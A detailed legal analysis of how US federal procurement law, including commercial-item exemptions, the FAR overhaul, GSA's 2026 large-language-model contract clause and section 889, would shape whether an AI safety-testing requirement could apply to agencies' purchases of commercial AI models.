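Suppose a consultancy sells the Agriculture Department a commercial service for processing farm loans and runs it on another company's model. Section 1906 requires a separate list of laws that do not apply to subcontracts under commercial contracts. The exceptions for penalties and express references are the same as for prime contracts, but the FAR Council must make a separate determination, and the list can include laws from before 1994.

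The Council could apply the testing act to the consultancy but not to its subcontractors. The consultancy would then have to make sure somebody had tested a model it didn't build, while the developer, which knows most about the model, would have no duty under the act. The consultancy could ask for a certificate in its own deal with the developer, but a small customer might not get one.

Section 1906 makes it harder for a developer to avoid a law by selling through a reseller. It doesn't authorize exemptions for subcontracts when the prime contractor merely resells another company's commercial products "without adding value". Under a literal reading, the testing act could still apply to the developer's sale to the reseller even if the main list exempted the reseller's sale to the agency.

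General supply agreements are more of a problem. In section 820 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2018, Congress narrowed the meaning of "subcontract" in section 1906 to exclude agreements to supply "commodities" that a contractor will use for several government and private customers and can't tie to any particular contract. If the consultancy uses one account with the developer for all its clients, the developer might argue that access to the model is such a commodity, like electricity.

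The argument isn't especially strong, because a commodity is usually a physical good or something interchangeable, and frontier models differ from one another. But if it succeeded, the exemption for subcontracts would be irrelevant, because there would be no subcontract. The testing act's duty on subcontractors might then not cover the developer either, unless Congress defined "subcontractor" more broadly.

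### The Defense Department's rule

The Defense Department has a parallel rule in 10 U.S.C. 3452, *Relationship of Other Provisions of Law to Procurement of Commercial Products*. For laws that apply to the whole government, the rule follows the FAR. If the testing act is on one of the FAR's commercial lists, it also doesn't apply to the department's commercial contracts of the kind that list covers. If the FAR Council has kept the act off the lists, section 3452 adds no exemption for government-wide laws.

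The department has separate rules for laws that apply only to defense purchases, and Congress rewrote these rules in December 2025. Until then, they worked much like section 1906. A defense-only law enacted after 13 October 1994 went on a list of exemptions unless the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment determined in writing that it should apply.

The new version has no cut-off date and no longer gives the decision to the Under Secretary. The DFARS must now list the defense-unique clause requirements that "may be applied" to commercial contracts, whereas under the old rule the department had to list the laws that would not apply to them. If Congress had put the testing requirement in a defense authorization act and applied it only to the Defense Department, its clause would have to be on the new list. Section 3452 doesn't expressly forbid unlisted clauses in prime contracts,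 but the natural reading is that they aren't allowed.

The Secretary of Defense must include clauses for a few laws that section 3452 names, such as the semiconductor ban in section 5949. The Secretary must also include any statute that refers specifically to section 3452 and provides that it applies to commercial contracts despite that section. Penalties alone no longer guarantee a law a place on the list, so a defense-only testing law with heavy fines but no reference to section 3452 could be left off.

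The department can also list requirements based on executive orders or its own acquisition policies, though separate limits apply to clauses that no statute requires. In principle, defense officials could add a safety clause or the "any lawful use" provision to the list without waiting for Congress.

Congress was more explicit about subcontracts. *Limitation on required flowdown of contract clauses to subcontractors*, 10 U.S.C. 3459, forbids the Secretary to require a clause in a commercial subcontract unless the clause is on the lists described in section 3452 or that section otherwise makes it applicable. Those lists, which are in the DFARS, are for defense-unique requirements. A government-wide safety clause in the FAR isn't one, so it is unclear how it would satisfy the limit.

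The consultancy's shared account with a developer is easier to classify under section 3452 than under section 1906. Section 3452 excludes from the term "subcontract" agreements to supply "products or services", not just commodities, for use in several contracts. Access to a model would almost certainly qualify. Section 3459 appears to bar the Secretary from requiring any clause in such an agreement unless the clause implements one of the laws the Secretary must list. If a defense contractor used a frontier model through its ordinary company account, the department could not pass a safety clause on to the developer without action by Congress.

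### What Congress would have to write

The path of the testing act depends on the purchase:

| Purchase | Provision | Default when the act doesn't mention commercial purchases | Who can make the act apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian prime contract | 41 U.S.C. 1906(b) | The act goes on the main list | FAR Council |
| COTS item | 41 U.S.C. 1907 | The act goes on the COTS list | Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy |
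| Subcontract under a commercial contract | 41 U.S.C. 1906(c) | The act goes on the subcontract list | FAR Council, by a separate determination |
| Defense contract, government-wide act | 10 U.S.C. 3452(a) | The FAR lists decide | FAR Council, or the Administrator for COTS items |
| Defense contract, defense-only version | 10 U.S.C. 3452(b) | The clause is not on the list of permitted requirements | Defense Department |

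Congress could settle nearly all of this with one sentence stating that the testing requirement applies to contracts and subcontracts for commercial products, commercial services and COTS items, notwithstanding sections 1905, 1906 and 1907 of title 41 and section 3452 of title 10. Congress has written laws that cover commercial products before, so doing it for AI would not be unusual.

The inapplicability list is therefore a weak barrier if Congress intends a law to cover commercial purchases. It is a much bigger problem for a safety requirement added to a large bill at the last minute, or for a compromise in which the sponsors win votes by dropping the sentence that overrides the list. Opponents might find it easier to remove a technical cross-reference than to vote against AI safety testing, and removing it would not change the law's title.

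### How the exemptions have grown

Since 2016, Congress has mostly made it harder to apply special rules to commercial sellers. The defense section originally referred to the FAR list. The authorization act for fiscal 2017 gave the Defense Department its own lists, with an initial cut-off date of 1 January 2015 for laws affecting its prime contracts. Section 837 of the act for fiscal 2019 moved this date back to 13 October 1994, which made two more decades of defense laws candidates for exemption.

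Congress also required the Defense Department, in section 849 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2018, to review the laws and clauses that still applied to its commercial purchases and propose exemptions unless it found a specific reason to keep a requirement. Section 839 of the act for fiscal 2019 required a similar review by the FAR Council for the whole government.

Seven years after section 839 became law, the FAR Council still described the review as future work, now as part of the overhaul. It called the section "an important action-forcing opportunity" to drop discretionary requirements that don't "directly further the efficiency and effectiveness of acquisition processes".

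Safety testing would do badly by that standard because it is meant to prevent harm and would probably make buying a model slower. Supporters could still appeal to national security. But if the testing act applied to commercial products only because of a written determination, a later Council could reconsider that determination in a review like this one. An express reference in the statute would be much harder to undo.

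The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act went further than the earlier changes. Wiley's *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition* traces the new defense clause list to section 1821 and the limit on subcontracts to section 1824. Previously, a defense-only law could apply to commercial sellers if the Under Secretary made an exception. Now the department must keep a list of everything it wants to impose on them, so industry can more easily see and oppose each addition.

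The fiscal 2027 bill could make another small change to section 3452. Section 802 of the chairman's version, as summarized in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would exempt a commercial contract from clauses in FAR Part 15, which covers negotiated contracts, if a Part 12 clause already dealt with the same matter. This would affect a safety condition only if the FAR Council wrote overlapping versions for the two parts.

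The House passed its defense bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). Congress was still negotiating the final text on 28 November (Huber, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*, 2026). Disagreements over military spending and Iran have made the bill's prospects unusually uncertain, and Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

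## When may an agency add its own clause to a commercial contract?

Suppose Congress never passes the testing act, but the Agriculture Department drafts its own clause requiring the developer of its chat assistant to publish a safety framework and keep it public for the length of the contract. The inapplicability list covers only laws, so it doesn't block this clause. But a separate limit restricts which clauses officials can put in commercial contracts.

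This limit also comes from the 1994 streamlining act and is now in 41 U.S.C. 3307. The statute requires the FAR to list the clauses for commercial contracts. As far as practicable, each listed clause should either implement a law or executive order that applies to commercial purchases or be consistent with standard commercial practice. Section 12.301(a) of the codified version of *Part 12* applies nearly the same rule to contracts, with "customary" in place of "standard".

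The department's clause doesn't implement any law or executive order. An executive order would provide the missing basis, as one did for the clause about texting while driving that is on the list for software contracts. Without one, the department has to either show that its clause is consistent with customary commercial practice, meaning the usual terms between private buyers and sellers in the same market, or get permission to depart from that practice.

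### Tailoring and waivers in the codified text

Most contracting officers no longer use the codified text, but the leading decisions interpret it, and it explains the customary-practice test more fully than its replacement does.

Codified FAR 12.302 allows a contracting officer to adapt ("tailor") the standard commercial terms in FAR 52.212-4 to a particular market after "appropriate market research". Seven paragraphs implement statutes, so the officer cannot change them. The officer can change the others, or add new terms in an addendum, if the result is consistent with customary practice for the item the agency is buying.

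The officer needs a waiver to add a term that departs from customary market practice. The request must describe that practice, explain why the government needs a different term, and include a determination that following the practice would be inconsistent with the government's needs. Who approves the request depends on the agency's procedures. A waiver can cover a single contract or a class of contracts for the same item.

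The Agriculture Department could probably describe the market and explain its reasons. It would have more difficulty determining that the usual commercial terms don't meet its needs, because it needs software that drafts memos and can already get that on those terms. It would have to argue that its needs are wider, for instance that it can't depend on a model the developer might suddenly withdraw after an accident. This argument is reasonable for a system that processes thousands of farm loans, but weak for a few dozen subscriptions.

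The codified text sets no minimum amount of market research, but DoD's class deviation requires defense contracting officers to at least contact knowledgeable people in government and industry about what the market offers and at what price. To justify a safety clause, an officer would also have to ask about contract terms, which sellers may be less willing to discuss.

If the department wanted the clause in all its AI contracts, it could use 12.301(f). This lets an agency require additional clauses in commercial contracts when a statute unique to that agency makes them necessary, or when either its senior procurement executive or its representative on the FAR Council approves. One senior official could therefore approve a safety clause for an entire department, but could not delegate the decision. Contracting officers would still need a waiver under 12.302 if the clause was inconsistent with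 customary practice.

### What happens when a supplier objects

Suppliers can enforce these limits by protesting to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress and recommends what an agency should do, or by suing in the Court of Federal Claims.

In *Verizon Wireless* (B-406854, 2012), GSA asked carriers to quote for government-wide agreements on mobile service and devices. Verizon protested that some of GSA's terms were inconsistent with customary commercial practice. GAO sustained the protest because GSA had not done enough market research to determine whether the terms were consistent with that practice. Under this decision, an agency can lose a protest even over a term that is common in the market if it merely assumed that the term was common.

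*CGI Federal v. United States* (2015) concerned a payment term. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services hires contractors to find improper Medicare payments and pays them a share of the money recovered. Contractors had been able to bill once the government recovered the money from a health care provider. In 2014, the agency proposed making them wait until the provider's challenge had passed a second level of appeal, which could take many months. CGI, one of the existing contractors, objected before the agency made any awards.

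The agency was ordering through GSA's Schedule, and the Court of Federal Claims held that the limit in Part 12 did not cover such orders because Part 8 of the FAR had its own ordering rules. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in these cases, reversed. It held that Part 12 applied to the orders and that the new payment terms were inconsistent with customary commercial practice. Because the agency had no waiver, it had broken the rule.

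The ruling matters for AI because agencies buy so much of it through the Schedule. If the lower court had been right, an agency could have avoided the limit just by ordering from GSA's catalog.

The limit mostly protects suppliers who object in time. A company generally has to challenge the terms of a solicitation before the deadline for offers, and an unusual clause that nobody challenges usually stays in the contract. A developer that already publishes a framework may have little reason to protest the Agriculture Department's clause, which would cost it almost nothing and might exclude a competitor. A developer without a framework would be more likely to object, as would a reseller with no control over what the developer publishes.

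### How the overhaul replaced the test with a list

Under the codified text, a contracting officer decides whether a clause belongs in a commercial contract by asking whether it implements a law or order or matches customary practice. The deviation text in *FAR Overhaul* has the officer mostly look the clause up in a table instead.

The table in FAR 12.205 has 63 clauses, counting variants of the same clause once. Each applies only if its own instructions call for it, so no contract includes them all. A short list of discretionary clauses covers contract types, options, data rights, construction and government property, none of which is an obvious place for an AI safety requirement. Contracting officers may not include any other clause unless their agency approves a deviation or its FAR supplement directs them to use it.

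According to PubKGroup, the overhaul removed 46 clauses from other parts of the FAR because commercial contracts no longer required them. Adding these to the 63 that remain suggests an earlier total of about 109, but this estimate is rough because the overhaul also merged clauses, including several security prohibitions that are now in one clause.

The overhaul removed both the 52.212-5 checklist and FAR 52.212-3, which had collected the statements that sellers must make about themselves. Before the overhaul, the FAR Council could have added an AI safety certificate to 52.212-3 and a safety clause to the checklist. It would now have to add them to two separate tables.

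The Defense Department's supplement has another 32 clauses in its general table for commercial contracts, some of which replace FAR clauses. Two of the 32, including one on cybersecurity certification, are based on the department's own security standards. A second table covers particular categories of purchase, such as information technology services and national security systems. The department could add an AI safety clause to the second table without applying it to purchases of boots or office chairs.

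Under the codified text, an agency needed a waiver to add a term that was unusual in the market. The deviation text instead uses waivers to let an agency drop a listed clause because it is unusual in the market. The head of the contracting activity, who runs an agency's buying office, can approve a waiver for one purchase, and the senior procurement executive can approve one for a class of purchases. Neither can waive a clause that implements a statute or executive order.

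If the FAR Council adopts a safety clause on its own judgment, any agency could waive it after finding that private buyers don't use such terms, even if the Council put the clause on the commercial list. At present, only the six clauses marked in the table as based on neither a statute nor an executive order can be waived this way.

The overhaul may have made it easier in one respect for an agency to add an unusual clause. The old waiver process required the agency to describe commercial practice first, but the deviation text doesn't expressly require that before the agency approves a deviation. The agency only has to follow the general rules on deviations in Part 1 and, for a class deviation, send a copy to the council that coordinates civilian or defense purchasing rules. GSA used a class deviation to issue its language-model clause.

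That doesn't make every deviation lawful. The preference for customary terms is still in 41 U.S.C. 3307, so a supplier could argue that an agency broke the statute even if it followed the deviation text. But the supplier would probably have a harder case than CGI did, because the court in *CGI Federal* interpreted the older regulation, and the statute's words "to the maximum extent practicable" give an agency some room to defend an unusual clause.

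The changes may also reopen the question about Schedule orders. Under the deviation text, agencies use the procedures in subpart 12.2 when no suitable government-wide contract exists. The rules on clauses have moved from a separate subpart into 12.2, so a government lawyer could argue that those rules don't cover Schedule orders. I don't expect this argument to succeed, because the bar on extra clauses is written to cover any solicitation or contract for commercial products, and Schedule contracts are commercial contracts.

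The stated purpose also changed in the deviation text. Schwabe's *Part 12—Acquisition of Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025), a law firm's marked-up comparison, shows that the FAR Council deleted language about policies "more closely resembling those of the commercial marketplace", and that the new opening is about streamlining purchases. A short list of clauses is easier to administer than a test of market custom, but a clause can now be on the list even if it resembles nothing in private contracts.

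### What the proposed rule would do

The FAR Council's September 2026 proposal would drop the tables, rely on each clause's own instructions about commercial use, and handle exceptions through deviations. According to the National Law Review (2026), this will probably shift much of the work of identifying the right clauses from contractors to the government.

| | Codified text | Deviation text | Proposed rule |
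|---|---|---|---|
| What qualifies a clause | A law, an executive order or customary practice | A place in the tables | An instruction that permits commercial use |
| How an agency adds an unusual clause | Waiver based on market research | Deviation, or a direction in the agency's supplement | Individual or class deviation |
| FAR 52.212-3 and 52.212-5 | In use | Removed | Removed |

Drafting mistakes would matter more under the proposal. If the FAR Council wrote a safety clause for "all AI contracts" but did not mention commercial purchases, the clause would be missing from most purchases of frontier models. An agency could add it only by approving a deviation.

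The proposal would also loosen the rule against requiring technical information that a software vendor doesn't customarily give the public. If the government had paid for specific changes to commercial software to meet the terms of a solicitation, it could require documentation of those changes, and the vendor could charge for the extra work. For example, if the Agriculture Department paid a developer to adapt a model for farm loans, it could ask for documents about the adaptation. The exception would not cover unpublished safety tests of the underlying model, which the developer had built at its own expense.

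### Is publishing a safety framework customary?

The Agriculture Department could defend its clause on the grounds that leading developers already do what it calls for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, and in 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish one. An agency could argue that a clause is not inconsistent with commercial practice if most sellers in the market already comply with it.

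But customary commercial practice concerns the terms on which companies buy and sell, and a seller can follow a policy without promising customers that it will. Many software companies publish a roadmap of future features, for instance, but few would accept a contract that required them to deliver everything on it. A private customer can read a developer's framework without a right to enforce it. The clause would give the department that right, and a developer that withdrew its framework could lose the contract.

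Businesses buying access to frontier models mostly negotiate about risks to themselves. They ask whether the developer will train on their data, how it protects that data, how reliable the service will be and who pays if the model's output infringes a copyright. Many want an independent security audit. Customers in regulated industries, such as banks, may also ask how the developer tested the model, because they have to manage risks from their suppliers. These requests demand less of the developer than a requirement to publish a policy on whether its next model could help someone build a biological weapon.

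Large companies' contracts with AI developers are usually confidential, so the department would have to ask developers and major customers what they had agreed to, rather than rely on standard terms posted online. Market research might show that some customers now require a published framework, but a few unusual contracts wouldn't make the term customary.

The result may depend on what "consistent with" means. If it means that private buyers commonly use the term, the department's clause would probably fail. If it means only that the term doesn't conflict with normal market practice, a duty to keep an existing document public might be allowed. *CGI Federal* doesn't settle this, because the payment terms in that case conflicted with normal practice and would have failed either test.

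I think the looser reading is defensible for a clause that only requires publication. It is much less plausible if the clause also specifies what the framework must contain or requires the government's consent to change it. Developers revise these frameworks as their models and business plans change, and private customers can't normally veto the revisions.

A duty to let the government test a model before release would be harder still to defend as customary. The deviation text directs agencies to rely on contractors to do the testing needed to ensure that commercial services meet the contract's terms. This doesn't exactly forbid safety tests, which have a different purpose, but it shows how little inspection the government normally expects to do when it buys a commercial service. The deviation text also omits the codified text's instruction that officers include other inspection procedures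 where needed for complex products or critical uses.

The same reasoning would cause problems for the Defense Department's "any lawful use" provision. Developers commonly restrict lawful uses of their models, so a term that removes every restriction looks less customary than a duty to publish a framework. Under the department's own deviation, officers may add a clause to a commercial contract only if the FAR or DFARS requires it or it is consistent with customary commercial practice. The department could put the provision in the DFARS or approve a deviation. It could also persuade a developer to change its license, which would make a government clause unnecessary.

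### Choosing the supplier instead

The Agriculture Department could avoid much of this trouble by considering safety when it chooses a supplier, because the bar on extra clauses doesn't stop an agency from deciding what to look for in an offer. Under the deviation text, agencies normally evaluate commercial offers on technical merit, price and past performance. If they use the standard evaluation provision, they should tailor it to the purchase and must include every factor they will apply. The department could give a better technical rating to a developer that publishes a framework and explains how it complies.

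Defense contracting officers already have to look beyond the product itself when they buy information technology for certain sensitive systems, because they must include supply chain risk as an evaluation factor. An AI safety factor could work similarly, though the Defense Department would have to explain how a developer's policies affected the department's own needs. Safety would be easier to defend as one factor among several than as a minimum requirement that excluded most of the market.

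But an evaluation factor applies only while the agency is choosing. A developer could publish a framework to win the order and take it down a month later without breaching the contract. To prevent that, the department would need a promise in the contract. If the developer offered one in its own license, the department could accept it as a commercial term. If the developer refused, the department would again need a deviation.

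## What did the General Services Administration's language-model clause show?

The Agriculture Department's safety clause is hypothetical, but GSA has put AI terms into commercial contracts without a new statute. Its clause on large language models (LLMs), GSAR 552.239-7001, went through three versions in less than seven months, and sellers filed detailed objections to the first two. The clause took effect, but it mainly protects the government's data.

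### From the March draft to the final clause

GSA posted the first draft on 6 March 2026, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) treats that dispute as part of the background, and parts of the draft look like a response to it. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contractors to license their AI for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the AI from refusing a request because of the developer's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the developer to retrain the model or alter its weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

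The Coalition for Government Procurement, a trade association of companies that sell commercial products to the government, explained the danger in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*. All modern models have guardrails, such as those against giving instructions for building weapons, and sellers might have had to remove them if they counted as discretionary policies. The exception for retraining would have protected refusals that a model learned in training, but probably not separate filters that check its answers. The clause could therefore have made the models that agencies use less safe.

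In June, GSA limited the license to the work in the contract. Law firms disagreed about whether GSA had kept the ban on refusals. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) listed the ban among the provisions that had barely changed, while *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (Mondaq, 2026) reported that GSA had removed it. Published accounts of the final clause don't mention a ban, so GSA had probably dropped it by September.

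The June wording below comes mostly from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), which the same association filed under a new name. Mondaq (2026) compares that draft with the final clause, and Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) gives the final deadlines.

| | 6 March draft | 17 June draft | Final clause, 28 September |
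|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", undefined | Any in which an LLM will process government data, except common products with an embedded LLM and incidental uses | Those in which an LLM is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Vendor's terms | Clause overrides them | Clause overrides them | Clause still overrides them, but yields to laws and mandatory government clauses |
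| Refusals by the model | None based on "discretionary policies" | Accounts conflict | No ban reported |
| Foreign components | Banned | Preference for US-run systems, with incidental foreign parts allowed | Similar preference, with an exception for fully open models |
| Use of government data | No training or commercial use | Also no sale or unauthorized transfer | No training for other customers or purposes unless the contract allows it |
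| Incident notice | 72 hours, including suspected incidents | 72 hours, including incidents at third parties that handle government data | 72 hours, if the incident affects the LLM in use and may affect government data |
| Notice of model changes | 7 days after finding weaker guardrails; 30 days to evaluate a major new version | 30 days before a planned material change; 7 days after finding weaker guardrails | As in June, plus 5 business days after a provider announces a model's retirement |
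| Flow-down | Prime contractor answers for every "Service Provider" | Separate clauses for four supply-chain roles | Subcontractors that work on the LLM and handle government data |
| "Unbiased AI" | "Commercial efforts" to keep the AI truthful and neutral | Contractor "must ensure" both | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |

### Which objections changed the text

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, according to FedScoop. Some of the later changes match sellers' requests so closely that the comments very likely caused them.

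The clause's scope is the clearest example. In August the Coalition asked GSA to count only data that somebody submits directly to the model, and the final clause uses almost the same test. The Coalition also worried about consultants who use AI to draft and summarize, and GSA excluded contractors' internal systems. But the Coalition didn't get an exemption for all AI features in commercial products. The June draft had exempted an LLM embedded in a word processor, for example, but FedScoop reports that the final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools.

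Sellers also defeated the ban on foreign components. The Coalition had argued that the ban would exclude products containing open-source models, because sellers often can't verify where those models were developed. The Professional Services Council (PSC 2026) welcomed the softer June approach but still called the flow-down duties, which contractors must pass on to their suppliers, unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GSA then exempted fully open models, whose developers also publish their code and data, from the flow-down of the foreign-control terms, but did not exempt models with only open weights.

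On ownership, the Coalition warned in March that a contractor who found a way to make AI safer during government work could not use it for other customers. Mondaq reports that the final clause lets contractors keep "general capability gains" that don't derive from government data. The government still has exclusive use of custom work done for it, so a developer who makes a safety improvement as part of that work might still be unable to use it for other customers.

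GSA tightened the clause's bias terms before loosening them. It changed the standard from "commercial efforts" in March to "must ensure" in June, and the Coalition replied that no existing model can guarantee truthful answers. The final standard is "reasonable efforts", and GSA removed the ban on embedding partisan judgments. A contractor's liability for the cost of removing a system after a termination for cause was unlimited in March and is now capped at 25 percent of the affected order.

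Sellers won concessions mainly on their costs and their property, and much less on what the government could do after buying. The clause still overrides vendors' commercial agreements, and the government can still test a model with its own benchmarks. FedScoop reports that the government can also suspend use of the model "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems.

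### How GSA avoided needing a statute

GSA first tried to add the clause through a refresh, the process it uses to update the terms of Schedule contracts. It initially gave sellers two weeks to comment on the March draft, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA later extended the deadline to 3 April and postponed the clause to a later refresh. In June, GSA published the second draft in a Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), which left open whether a deviation or a formal rule would follow.

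GSA chose a deviation from its own supplement. The July edition of the memorandum behind it, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), covers all GSA contracting activities. It is mostly about shortening the supplement, but it also allows GSA to add language that an executive order or an OMB memorandum requires.

ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that the memorandum dates approval of the LLM section to July, before the comment period ended on 3 August. GSA probably hadn't settled the wording in July, because the final text includes changes that sellers requested in August, and the July edition gives the same approval date for many unrelated parts of the supplement.

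The clause fits both exceptions to the bar on extra clauses in commercial contracts because GSA approved a deviation and its supplement now directs contracting officers to use the clause. A seller could still object under 41 U.S.C. 3307, and the Coalition complained that the June draft departed from common commercial practice.

GSA also found a simple way to make the clause override vendors' licenses. The drafts declared it part of the list of what the agency is buying, which ranks first in the standard commercial terms. The final clause "supplements, and does not replace or modify" those terms, but it still overrides vendors' licenses, and Mondaq expects sellers to keep objecting to that. GSA appears to have dropped the ban on refusals, so a developer's usage policy can probably apply alongside the clause. An agency could use the same method to make a safety condition, or an "any lawful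 use" provision, override a vendor's license.

This success is only limited evidence that a requirement for safety testing would succeed too, because GSA had support from the White House. The March draft cited an OMB memorandum for its definition of American AI and an executive order for its definition of an LLM. The drafts cited nothing comparable in support of safety testing. GSA could perhaps defend safety testing as essential to sound procurement, which Koses's memorandum also accepts as a reason for a rule, but that would be harder to argue than citing an order from the President.

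A requirement to certify safety tests would face another obstacle, because GSA's revised supplement forbids requiring certifications from contractors unless 41 U.S.C. 1304 allows them. A duty to hand over existing test results might avoid this problem, since the developer would provide documents without making a formal certification.

### What the final clause leaves out

As law firms and reporters describe it, the final clause would not require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, publish a safety framework, or hold back a model that failed a test. Agencies can test what they buy, but they may lack the staff and expertise for difficult tests, such as those for biological weapons risks.

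The clause requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakens a model's guardrails. This is the closest the clause comes to a continuing safety duty. But it applies only when guardrails weaken, so the contractor would not have to report a model whose guardrails were weak from the start. The contractor also would not have to give this notice for a much more capable model with the same guardrails, although it would have to give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model.

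The incident-reporting requirement has a similar gap because it concerns the security of government data. If a model helped a user plan a chemical attack but leaked no data, the contractor would apparently have nothing to report under the clause. To prevent duplicate reports, the Coalition had asked GSA to define AI incidents separately from ordinary cybersecurity incidents. Such a definition could also have been a first step toward requiring safety reports. GSA kept the focus on data and let contractors reuse certain reports they already file under other cybersecurity rules.

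The clause also requires reasonable means of human oversight, including a summary of the steps a system records as it works, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. This should help an agency check what an AI agent did with a file, but it gives the agency little information about how the developer evaluated the underlying model. The March draft would also have let agencies request existing documents such as system cards (the reports that developers publish about their models), but the only testing methods it specifically mentioned were for detecting bias.

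Strict privacy rules can hinder safety work. The June draft required automated controls to keep contractors' staff from viewing government data in normal operations. The Coalition asked whether this forbade human review for safety or abuse detection. FedScoop reports that the final clause allows access for security and technical support "only to the extent necessary", which may permit some monitoring.

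### Purchases and developers beyond its reach

If the Agriculture Department orders its chat assistant through the Schedule, the clause can apply once GSA has added it to the seller's Schedule contract. The department doesn't have to use the clause in contracts it signs itself, and the clause doesn't cover the Defense Department's prototype agreements.

The consultancy that processes farm loans might fall outside the clause too. If it runs the model on its internal system and gives the department only finished loan files, the exclusion for back-office use probably applies, even though the model reads government data. The clause is then automatically deleted from the contract unless the contracting officer has specified otherwise. Legal 500 advises contractors to check whether the clause applies to each order, so sellers will often be the first to judge their own duties.

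Even when the clause covers a purchase, it may not bind the model's developer. Nvidia's external affairs chief told GSA that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final flow-down rule largely takes that approach. If a cloud company runs a model on its own servers and the developer never handles an agency's prompts, the clause need not flow down to the developer. This is sensible for protecting data, but a safety condition needs nearly the opposite rule, because the developer decided which safety tests to run.

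A contractor may also find it hard to get a developer to accept new terms. The Coalition told GSA that major developers use standard terms they won't negotiate, and that they don't sign statements of compliance for individual customers. Sellers have an interest in exaggerating this difficulty, but a small software firm probably has little influence over a frontier developer. The Coalition suggested that GSA negotiate with the developers itself and publish a list of those it had accepted. That could work well for a safety condition, since GSA already negotiates directly with some developers through OneGov. The final clause instead lets contractors use attestations and existing audit or certification materials to show that they have vetted their suppliers.

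### The first weeks in force

The clause has applied to new GSA solicitations since 19 October, but it will reach the Schedule more slowly. According to MeriTalk, GSA plans to add it there through refreshes and mass modifications, which change many existing contracts at once. Contracting officers can also add it to other existing contracts, but Koses's memorandum requires "appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor must get something of value in return.

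The October accounts mention no awards under the clause, no developer that refused it and no protest against it. It is too early to take this as acceptance, because many sellers had not yet had to sign. The Schedule modifications will be a better test, because companies already selling AI through the catalog will have to decide whether to accept the new terms. Mondaq notes that the final clause still refers to the four supply-chain roles from the June draft but no longer defines them, and that it is unclear whether GSA will issue revised clauses for each role.

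## How have other restrictions been made to reach commercial products?

GSA put its language-model terms into commercial contracts through a deviation that it can withdraw. Several older restrictions are based on statutes and apply more widely, even to a single purchase on a government charge card. Most ban named foreign suppliers, which is easier than judging a developer's safety practice, but a safety condition would have to go through the same legal steps.

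### Section 889

Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 is the most far-reaching of these laws. It targets telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and certain video surveillance and telecommunications equipment from three other Chinese companies, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. It has two parts, with different effective dates.

Under Part A, in force since 13 August 2019, agencies may not "procure or obtain" anything that uses the covered equipment as a substantial or essential component, or as critical technology. The interim rule, published in the Federal Register as *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2019), requires sellers to state in each offer whether they will supply such equipment, and to report any they find later. The ban and the duty to report extend to subcontractors,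 but only the company bidding for the contract has to make the statement.

Part B, in force since 13 August 2020, bars agencies from contracting with a company that relies on the covered equipment anywhere in its own business, even for work unrelated to federal contracts, according to the Federal Register's *Prohibition on Contracting With Entities Using Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services* (2020). If a software company ran its office network on Huawei routers, the Agriculture Department couldn't buy a license from it without a waiver, even if no government data passed through the routers.

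Part B is the closest precedent for an AI safety condition because Congress used it to make the sale of ordinary commercial products depend on how the seller runs its business outside government work.

But Part B applies only to the prime contractor. The FAR Council reasoned that an agency "enters into a contract" only with the prime, so the ban on use could not flow down to subcontractors. It also applied the ban only to the company that signs, though it considered adding that company's domestic parents, subsidiaries and affiliates. A safety law with the same wording would cover the consultancy that processes farm loans with another company's model, but not the model's developer. The consultancy would comply easily because it develops no models.

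A law worded more like Part A would work better. It could forbid agencies from obtaining any service that uses a model whose developer has not published a safety framework. The restriction would then cover a consultancy that uses such a model in its work for an agency, just as Part A covers any product that contains a Huawei component.

### How it reached commercial purchases

Section 889 doesn't mention commercial products, so by default it would have gone on the list of laws that don't apply to commercial purchases. The FAR Council kept it off by determining in writing that the rule should cover commercial purchases and small contracts, and the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy did the same for COTS items. They made these determinations for Part A in 2019 and Part B in 2020.

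Each time, they explained their reasoning in one paragraph. They said that buying from these suppliers, or from companies that used them, created an "unacceptable level of risk", and that the risk was no lower when the product was also sold to the public or the purchase was small. The Council also added text to the rules on micro-purchases.

Supporters of an AI testing law could similarly argue that a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is no less dangerous because millions of people already subscribe to it. The precedent shows that a short explanation can be enough to support the determination, but a Council that disliked the law could decline to make it.

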